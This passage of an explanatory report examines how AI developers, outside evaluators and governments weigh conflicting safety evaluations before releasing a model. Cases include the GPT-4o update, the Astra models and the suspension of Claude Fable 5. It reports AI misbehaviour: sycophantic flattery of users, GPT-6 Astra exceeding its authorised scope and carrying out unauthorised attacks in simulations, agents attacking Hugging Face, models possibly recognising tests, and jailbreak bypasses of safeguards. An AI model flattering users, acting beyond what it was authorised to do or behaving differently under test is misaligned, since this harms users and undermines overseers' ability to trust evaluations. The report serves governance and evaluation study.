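A grader made by one of the two companies could favour that company's models. The good results for o3 make a strong bias towards Claude unlikely, but a small one remains possible. The conditions were also unequal, because Anthropic knew its own models better and tested them without extended reasoning. For these reasons, Bowman and colleagues avoid precise comparisons between the two companies' models. They also warn that the absolute scores are meaningless, because they depended heavily on a fairly arbitrary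 set of 250 starting prompts. The two companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings.

To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the test, each company would have to run its tests on both companies' models under matching settings. If both sets of tests ranked the models the same way, the ranking would probably reflect the models. If each company's model scored higher on that company's own tests, the difference would more likely come from the tests.

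Governments have tried to address the problem by running joint tests. In July 2025, UK AISI announced a joint testing exercise on AI agents by the international network of government institutes. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on hacking. The other participants were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. The purpose was to find out which choices in the method cause problems, so the participants treated the models' scores as secondary. A year later, the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance covers how to keep evaluations comparable, including the settings used to produce a model's answers and the criteria used to score them.

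Sharing methods removes accidental disagreements between evaluators, but it can also lead them all to make the same mistake. In 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly concluded that the model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Their joint conclusion is closer to one careful result than to two independent ones.

### Combining a pass with a finding

When two evaluators test for the same problem and only one finds it, Bayes' rule can combine their results. In the earlier example, where 100 of 1,000 models had the problem, a test with 60% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate passed 40 faulty models and 855 sound ones. Suppose a second test, with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate, flags a model that passed the first.

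The second test would flag 32 of the 40 faulty models and, by mistake, about 86 of the 855 sound ones. The probability that a model has the problem if it passed the first test but was flagged by the second is 32 ÷ (32 + 85.5), or about 27%. Based on the flag alone, the probability would have been 47%, and based on the pass alone, about 4.5%. Averaging the two verdicts or letting the majority decide would discard this information.

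The calculation assumes that the tests' errors are independent, and often they aren't. Both evaluators may use the same benchmark or harness, so both will miss a problem it doesn't cover. A model that recognises one simulated company as a test will probably recognise another. AI graders from the same family may miss the same things, which is one reason METR recommends using several different AI models for important reviews.

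Shared errors can raise or lower the probability that a model that passes the first test and fails the second is faulty. If the first test misses every faulty model that the second test misses, only 20 faulty models pass the first and fail the second, and the probability drops to about 19%. If instead the second test gives a false alarm on every sound model that the first does, only 45 sound models pass the first and fail the second, and the probability rises to about 42%. With both kinds of overlap it is about 31%. An evaluator who doesn't know how the errors overlap should therefore report a range of roughly 19% to 42%, and even that range depends on knowing the prior and the error rates.

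Checking the finding is usually the quickest way to narrow the range. If the second evaluator can cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 0.1%, for example by demonstrating a working attack, the probability rises from 27% to about 97% despite the pass. The main way UK AISI's result on Astra could be a false alarm is if the model attacked only because it had correctly worked out that nothing was real. Repeating OpenAI's planted-answer test would not show whether that was so.

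## How do developers settle conflicting assessments before release?

In the last example, one evaluator passed the model and another gave a warning, which left a 27% chance that the model had the problem. Someone still has to decide whether that is low enough to release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for such decisions, and under all three, the company that built the model decides.

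### Who decides

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first run automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that the model may have reached the High or Critical level. They put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a study by outside evaluators. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, and the group judges whether the planned protections are sufficient. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the decision.

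| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assesses | Internal teams, plus outsiders where OpenAI sees a need | Internal teams, with outside feedback | Internal teams, using early-warning tests |
| Recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write the reports | Staff who write the safety case |
| Decides | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A company governance body |
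| Can overrule | Board of directors | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision before release | Not clearly assigned |
| Records | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports; the group's decision and reasons | Risk Report every three to six months; a system card per model | Safety case; a model card |

In Anthropic's column, the decision-makers come from version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) and the records from version 3 (February 2026). Google DeepMind's column is based on version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of Anthropic's directors. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

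Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under version 3, assesses the whole company, including models that only its staff use. It distinguishes between the risk Anthropic adds to that from other developers and the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. Future editions are to discuss the key decisions Anthropic has made since the previous one, so outsiders may wait months for that discussion, although they get a system card at release.

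None of the three procedures has a set rule for resolving conflicts between two assessments. At OpenAI, the chair of the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision within the group, but the company's leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve for one year. Leadership can reject the group's recommendation or decide without it, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI's framework has no rule for weighing an outside evaluator's finding against an internal result. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but not whether leadership followed the group's advice.

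Anthropic's two decision-makers could disagree, and Google DeepMind's governance body could receive a safety case that some of the company's researchers dispute. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve companies' frameworks and found that most do not make clear who has the final decision or a veto. OpenAI's framework is clearer than most about who decides, but it explains less clearly how they reach a decision.

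### Three decision rules

Developers can treat a threshold as reached unless the evidence rules it out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, explains that the company has sometimes done this without direct evidence that a model had crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind's early-warning tests are similarly meant to raise an alert before a model reaches the dangerous level.

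Under this rule, a null result counts only if the test was sensitive enough. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Suppose the developer wants the chance that a released model is dangerous to be below 1% unless it has stronger safeguards. A model that passes the test with 60% sensitivity still has a 4.5% chance of being dangerous, so all 1,000 models get stronger safeguards, including the 900 that don't need them. With 95% sensitivity, that chance falls to 0.6%, and the developer can clear every model that passes. Only the 45 sound models that fail then get safeguards they don't need, though 5 dangerous models are cleared. Avoiding unnecessary safeguards is therefore a good reason to pay for a more sensitive test.

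Another rule is to let any single serious finding block the release. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra, which had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. This rule can let a poorly tested model through, because inadequate tests may find nothing serious. It can also produce many false alarms. If a developer runs ten independent tests that each raise a false alarm for 5% of sound models, about 40% of sound models will fail at least one. If confirming each finding before it counts cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1% per test, about 1% will.

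The third rule is to weigh all the evidence together, which the Preparedness Framework calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A null result then counts for as much as the test's sensitivity justifies. But the decision-maker also has to weigh two possible mistakes, releasing a dangerous model and delaying a sound one. Delay has the lower expected cost when

probability of a problem > cost of a needless delay ÷ (cost of a needless delay + cost of a wrong release)

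If a wrong release would do 20 times as much harm as a needless delay, the highest acceptable chance of a problem is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The model with a 27% chance of a problem should wait, while a model that has passed the weaker test has a 4.5% chance, just under the limit, and can be released. If a wrong release would do 100 times as much harm, the limit falls to about 1%, and passing the weaker test is no longer enough. For catastrophic risks, weighing the evidence therefore leads to much the same decisions as the "cannot rule out" rule.

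People who agree on the 27% can still disagree about the release because they differ on how bad each of the two mistakes would be. Outsiders can't check how a developer weighs them. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, partly because the frameworks use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

Anthropic also weighs risks against benefits. In February 2026, it concluded that the risks it had assessed were low and that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the work kept the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. It rated the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty". A strict "cannot rule out" rule might have led to a different decision there, depending on how much uncertainty it allowed.

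### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts

In April 2025, OpenAI weighed conflicting evidence about an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. According to the account it published in early May, its automated tests looked good and the small number of users who had tried the update liked it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI acted on the favourable results and finished rolling out the update on 25 April.

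The new version turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. They validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the version on 28 April and later called the release the wrong decision.

The two kinds of evidence conflicted less than they seemed to. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and people often like being flattered, so the user trial could hardly have detected the problem and might even have rewarded it. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which made the trial a poor check on the training. Because the trial's sensitivity to sycophancy was close to zero, its favourable results provided almost no evidence about it, and the testers' unease was the only relevant evidence OpenAI had. But the testers hadn't named sycophancy either, and were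 more concerned about tone and style.

OpenAI then promised to block launches over behaviour problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the user trials looked good. This moves OpenAI towards the single-finding rule. Testers often feel vaguely uneasy about a model, so the rule could stop many harmless updates unless someone quickly investigates their concerns. In this case, a day spent comparing the old and new versions in conversations like the ones that had bothered the testers might have revealed the flattery.

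The Safety Advisory Group's procedure was not designed for this kind of case. OpenAI had updated the Preparedness Framework only ten days before the release. The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so it excludes flattery no matter how many people are affected.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

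OpenAI applied the "cannot rule out" rule to GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that, after expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, it could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking ability. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests.

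OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. The score was hard to interpret because Astra might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore sought better evidence by building a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, a widely used engine for running web code. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and, starting from an ordinary user account, took full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI rated the model Critical.

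The rule worked well here. A short test was enough to start the precautions, and 25 days of further work settled the question. If the alarm had been false, OpenAI would have lost a few weeks on one model.

OpenAI's conduct is harder to reconcile with another rule in its Preparedness Framework, which tells the company to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The framework also states that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. The company was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that work on Astra was still paused then and would stay paused until OpenAI had moved it to more secure systems.

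On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra after setting new security requirements for it. Four days later, it gave Astra the Critical rating and, in the same post, declared the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI may well have been right, but the framework's April 2025 text sets no standard for safeguards at the Critical level, so outsiders have nothing to compare them with. OpenAI's written rule called for a complete halt, but in practice the company judged which work was secure enough to continue.

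### Restricting access when the evidence is thin

OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra's advanced hacking abilities, and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

A restricted release is a sensible response to limited evidence, because it limits the damage if the assessment was too optimistic. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use the model for a serious attack. Ten million users would include about 100 such people, while a group of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of including even one. Identity checks should lower that chance further.

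The restriction is only as effective as the safeguards that stop everyone else from using the blocked functions. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers have to catch the requests that Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause legitimate users more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

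Choosing trustworthy users does much less to stop a model from exceeding its instructions, because the model can do so while working for an honest customer. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. In ChatGPT, the monitor may pause a task and ask the user to review it. When a customer's own software is running the model, the task stops instead.

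### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This looks most like the single-finding rule. Unlike in the GPT-4o case, the unfavourable result came from tests of the behaviour that worried OpenAI, so good scores on other tests could do little to offset it.

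In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the halted model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and found it strange that anyone would debate holding it back. He noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether OpenAI had applied a strict standard or found a severe fault.

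Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but warned that if OpenAI trains a model to do better on the tests that revealed the fault, the scores may improve while the cause remains. He wants evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests, so a developer should reserve some tests until after the repair.

GPT-6 Astra, which customers were already using, had meanwhile carried out unauthorised attacks in UK AISI's simulations. A developer that blocks one model for going beyond its authorised scope needs a reason to keep offering another that may do the same. The fault could be rarer in the older model, for example, or monitoring could contain it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for a new review when there is reasonable evidence that safeguards aren't working as expected, but it doesn't specify what result would lead the company to withdraw a model.

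OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after it shelved the model's predecessor. A day later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before internal use and again before public use. OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases, and it accepts that these requirements slow its releases. The post is less definite about who checks the reviews, since the Safety Advisory Group "may" look at the company's determinations.

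### How a nuclear regulator handles dissent

A tester who thinks something is wrong needs a way to make the organisation respond. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has a written procedure for this, the differing professional opinions programme. NRC employees and contractors may use it when they disagree with a management decision or the prevailing staff view on a technical, legal or policy question.

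At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a dissenter normally raises the matter with a supervisor first, and then files a written statement. If the statement meets the programme's criteria, a senior manager appoints a small panel to review it, and the dissenter can propose candidates for one seat. The panel investigates and writes a report, and the manager then decides and explains the decision in writing. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal to a more senior official. The NRC publishes a summary of the outcome and, if the dissenter asks, can release the full file after removing sensitive information. Its rules forbid retaliation.

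OpenAI's framework has a few of these elements. OpenAI keeps a record of the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. Any employee can report a possible violation of the framework or a concern about how the company is applying it, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports. But someone who thinks a test was too weak to support a "High, not Critical" rating may not be alleging a violation. The framework does not give that person a review panel, a written answer, an appeal or a published record.

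A procedure like the NRC's would also preserve people's initial opinions. Five Anthropic employees changed their survey answers about Claude Opus 4.6. If they had written down the reasons for their original answers before changing them, METR could have read those reasons.

The full NRC procedure takes months, which is far too slow for a release decision. The NRC also has a quicker procedure, the non-concurrence process, for documents still in preparation. An employee who disagrees with a draft can decline to sign off on it and give written reasons, and managers have to respond before issuing the document. A developer could do much the same in a day or two. Each dissenting reviewer would write a page, and the decision-maker would answer it. The system card would then report the disagreement, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend for disputes about how to interpret a test.

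The comparison is limited because the NRC manager who rules on a dissent works for an agency that does not earn money when a reactor starts up. At an AI company, the person who makes the final decision on any appeal would work for a company that profits from the release.

### Judgement by an interested party

Developers have good reasons to want room for judgement, because a fixed rule would have to name a score, and scores can be misleading. Astra's perfect result on ExploitBench might have come from its training data, and its score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles depended heavily on the harness. OpenAI explains that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't establish that it has. A rule that treated every high score as proof of reaching the threshold would therefore raise false alarms. Relying on low scores as proof of safety would miss models whose full abilities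 a short test hadn't revealed. Stelling and colleagues, who criticise the frameworks, accept that discretion may be pragmatic given the technical uncertainty.

The critics mainly object that the company using this discretion has an interest in the release. The earlier formula shows how that interest can change a decision without any dishonesty. Suppose a wrong release would do society 20 times as much harm as a needless delay, but the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm from the release and all of the harm from the delay. The highest acceptable chance of a problem is still 4.8% for society, but it is 1/3, or about 33%, for the developer, which would therefore release the model with a 27% chance of a problem. A company that fears for its reputation, or whose leaders care about the public, will set a lower limit than 33%, but its interest in the release always pushes that limit up.

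Other dangerous industries counter that pressure by employing people whose job is to object. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap with methods that at least one AI company has already committed to.

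Stelling and colleagues graded what the companies had written, which may make a company look more or less careful than it is. The criteria also come from a framework proposed by Campos, who co-wrote the paper, and others. The auditors would still be missing under different criteria, but the percentages would change.

Another criticism concerns the wording of the safeguard requirements. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the general direction of OpenAI's protections against misuse but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". If it is unclear how much assurance is enough, a reviewer who thinks the safeguards are too weak can't point to a requirement that they fail.

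OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions constrain OpenAI, but being slightly more protective than the least careful company is a low standard if that company's safeguards keep getting weaker. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken across the industry when developers measure their risk against competitors.

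The strongest evidence in developers' favor is that OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, both against its commercial interest. But it made these decisions in the months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, when a second serious incident would have been unusually damaging. The decisions are therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do without a recent incident.

People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, acknowledged that pausing the training of the company's most capable models in September weakened its competitive position. They propose common standards that would require every developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. If rivals had to wait too, a needless delay would harm each company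 less, and its own limit would move closer to society's. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield, one of the researchers who commented on GPT-6.1 Astra, wants governments rather than AI companies to write such rules.

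## What happens when outside evaluators or governments disagree with the developer?

An outside evaluator who thinks a model is unsafe cannot stop its release, because developers' own procedures leave that decision with the company. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes leading developers' practice, outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but do not replace them. Governments have more power. In June 2026, the US government forced a newly released model offline about a day after hearing of a fault in its safeguards.

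### What an outside evaluator can do

Most evaluators first report their findings to the developer privately. This is often the most useful step, because the developer can fix the fault, as OpenAI did when SecureBio found the drop in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals. But if the developer rejects the finding, nobody else hears of it. Evaluators also have a reason to put bad news gently. METR has disclosed that working with unreleased models and using companies' products without paying the full cost "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", as NPR reports. METR takes no other payment from the companies or their employees.

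Publishing the finding puts more pressure on the developer, if the evaluator's terms allow it. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its sabotage report. SecureBio has stronger terms, under which developers see its public reports in advance and can point out confidential business information but cannot remove unfavourable results. When SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. It also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, so readers don't have to rely on the developer's summary.

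Researchers who have no agreement with a developer often have nowhere to send a jailbreak. Most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from the programmes through which outsiders report security flaws, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. But Anthropic's programme for its model Claude Fable 5 accepts them from anyone, without a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can publish a jailbreak once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. The programme doesn't pay, and it covers only hacking.

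An evaluator can also decline to give a verdict, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6. This accurately reflected what its tests could support, but it did not delay Anthropic's release of the model.

Finally, an evaluator can withdraw. SecureBio reserves the right to decline an evaluation if the protections against harmful use of its testing are inadequate. It could presumably also have refused a four-day test of GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI could still have launched the model, and the public would have had no SecureBio report. A threat to withdraw would be more effective if all evaluators insisted on the same minimum terms.

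### What AEF-1 asks of evaluators

The AEF-1 standard is an attempt to set such terms. NPR describes it as a set of "minimum operating conditions". Its requirements cover access and resources, conflicts of interest, the evaluator's control over its analysis, openness about methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information. Few testing windows have met its guideline of 20 business days.

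SecureBio has published how it meets each of these. On independence, it lets some companies pay the cost of an assessment, takes no money from others, and discloses which applies. Payment never depends on the results, and no developer may control its research. SecureBio chooses the methods and interprets the evidence itself.

The evaluator discloses the tests it ran, the model versions, and the tools and settings. It goes beyond AEF-1 by keeping some tasks fully private and checking whether models do worse on them than on the tasks it has shared. A large gap would suggest that a developer had trained on the shared tasks. The evaluator also gives developers only summary scores, so they can't correct a model task by task.

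*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), similarly recommends that evaluators disclose as much as possible by default. This would let readers judge an evaluation's quality and limits, and let other evaluators repeat it where feasible.

AEF-1's main weakness is that it applies to evaluators and not to developers. An evaluator that gets too little time has to report this, but the developer doesn't have to give it more. Disclosing a conflict of interest also doesn't remove it. Even an evaluator that takes no money from the developer depends on that developer for access to its next model.

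### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and promptly told the company about the finding. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day.

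Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) makes Amazon's approach sound more deliberate. In that account, Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report on the jailbreak, and at least five other companies also contacted the administration.

The two sides also describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Shortly after 5 p.m., the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check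 its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, and the talks lasted more than two weeks. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

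The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, but only for approved organisations. This suggests the government worried at least as much about who was using the model as about the particular bypass.

### Anthropic's case

The parties agree that Amazon found a bypass but disagree about how serious it was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work. In Anthropic's tests, many weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, also found the flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

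The comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report added little to what attackers could already get, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself. The report contained a sample of what the bypass could produce, and it might also have worked on flaws that only Fable 5 can find. To rule this out, someone would have to try the bypass on targets where the weaker models fail. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no abilities unique to its Mythos-class models, but its post doesn't describe such a test. The post also doesn't give the number of attempts each model needed, so a model that succeeded once in fifty attempts would look the same as one that succeeded every time.

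Anthropic's account also doesn't fully match its own risk categories. In a later post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic classifies finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk, and developing exploits as high-risk work that the safeguards should block. Most of Amazon's results are low-risk by that standard, but the one demonstration of an attack seems closer to high-risk, even if other models could have written it.

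Outside security experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that defenders normally ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Few of them are likely to have seen the report, and people who defend networks have an interest in keeping a useful tool, though they also know better than most what an attacker can do without it.

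### The government's and Amazon's accounts

Press reports differ on the reason Lutnick gave. A Reuters report in Dawn says he cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. A Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), says he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, but cited laws on technology with intelligence uses. Both news agencies had seen the letter. Perhaps Lutnick named the general danger without explaining why these two models posed it.

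Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which belongs to the same department. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said this kind of letter didn't require a formal review.

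A person close to Anthropic told Reuters, in the report Dawn carried, that the government had helped test Fable 5 before release and had approved its deployment. This account is compatible with Kessler's, since the bypass was new evidence that could have changed the government's assessment. But the government had less than two days between Jassy's call and the order, which was hardly enough time to repeat Amazon's work and run the same requests on other models. Anthropic said at the time that it had received only "verbal evidence" of the bypass.

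Amazon's spokesperson has said publicly only that governments often ask a large cloud provider for advice on security risks. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Fable 5. If so, the government's order against a single company was much narrower than the concern he raised. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) also points out that it is unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to run the tests. Amazon stood to lose a lot of money from the suspension, so it is less likely to have exaggerated the finding to hurt Anthropic.

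Earlier distrust may also have mattered more than the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told the officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. Anthropic had also fallen out with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. In this reading, the jailbreak triggered the order but was not the main reason for it, and better evidence about the jailbreak might not have prevented the order.

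A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was overconfident and dismissed the report as an isolated problem. The source said the suspension would never have happened if the company had fixed the fault or paused access.

### A retest, then a settlement

During the suspension, Anthropic, Amazon and the government reviewed the evidence together. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to a weaker model. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI then tested the old and new safeguards, and its researchers agreed, in Anthropic's words, that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong".

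If CAISI considered the old safeguards extraordinarily strong too, the government's order is harder to justify. But safeguards that are strong overall can still have a serious weakness, and the 99% figure applies only to one known technique. Later in the summer, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* added some independent support. Of the four models it covered, Fable 5 was one of the two hardest to jailbreak.

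Lutnick's explanation for lifting the order was brief. In a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, he had obtained three promises from Anthropic:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
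- to work with the government on protocols for these and future models
- to report malicious activity

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report.

The settlement doesn't prove that either side was right. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would have been hard with its best models offline, so it had a strong reason to accept terms even if it thought the order was baseless. The government could present the new classifier as a concession it had won, even if the old one had been adequate.

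On 12 June, the parties had no agreed way to measure the problem. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the government called it a threat to national security, but neither could check the other's claim. The government also acted before the two sides had jointly reproduced the finding. A better procedure would start with a retest. For example, the developer could have restricted the affected function for three days while CAISI repeated the attack and tried it on other models. This would have disrupted users far less than the 18 days of controls did, and if the bypass had proved serious, the government would have had a much stronger case for keeping the model offline.

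### Two ways to score a jailbreak

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The think tank CNAS had already proposed another in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), and the two overlap considerably.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
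| How many kinds of harmful task does it work on? | Breadth of capability gain | Universality |
| How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | No separate criterion |
| How easily can other people obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Does it still work in long conversations and agent runs? | No separate criterion | Depth |

Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators score the four criteria and add up the results to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The result can go up afterwards, for instance if the fault will take a long time to fix, but it can't go down. If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and it gets level 0, however widely known or easy to use it is.

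That rule would have been decisive for Fable 5. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the capability gain was zero or close to it. An official who suspected that the bypass could do more would have given a higher score and gone on to the other three criteria. The scale would have narrowed the disagreement to whether the bypass works on problems that weaker models can't solve, which CAISI could have tested.

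The result also depends on the date and on which tools count as existing ones. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have scored high, but one that finds it today scores zero because every scanner detects it. This makes sense as a measure of added risk. However, the leaderboard's testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, and if evaluators count such models as existing tools, one company's weak safeguards make a jailbreak of another company's model look less serious.

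CNAS's depth criterion would be a useful addition to Anthropic's draft, because a jailbreak that works for one reply is much less useful to a hacker than one that keeps working through a long agent task. CNAS notes that, according to Fable 5's model card, UK AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days. Anthropic therefore released the model knowing that experts could get past its safeguards. If every model with a known jailbreak had to be suspended, Fable 5 could not have launched, and probably no other leading model could have either.

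The proposals differ more on who scores jailbreaks. Anthropic plans to use its scale to decide how quickly to respond to new ones, and hopes that companies and governments will adopt a common version. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to receive each report, reproduce the attack and its variants, test other models and judge the severity. Government scoring would take the judgment away from a developer with an interest in a low score, but neither agency would be fully neutral. CAISI is part of the department that issued the order against Anthropic, and the NSA had reportedly wanted controls before the bypass came to light.

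### Formal powers over a release

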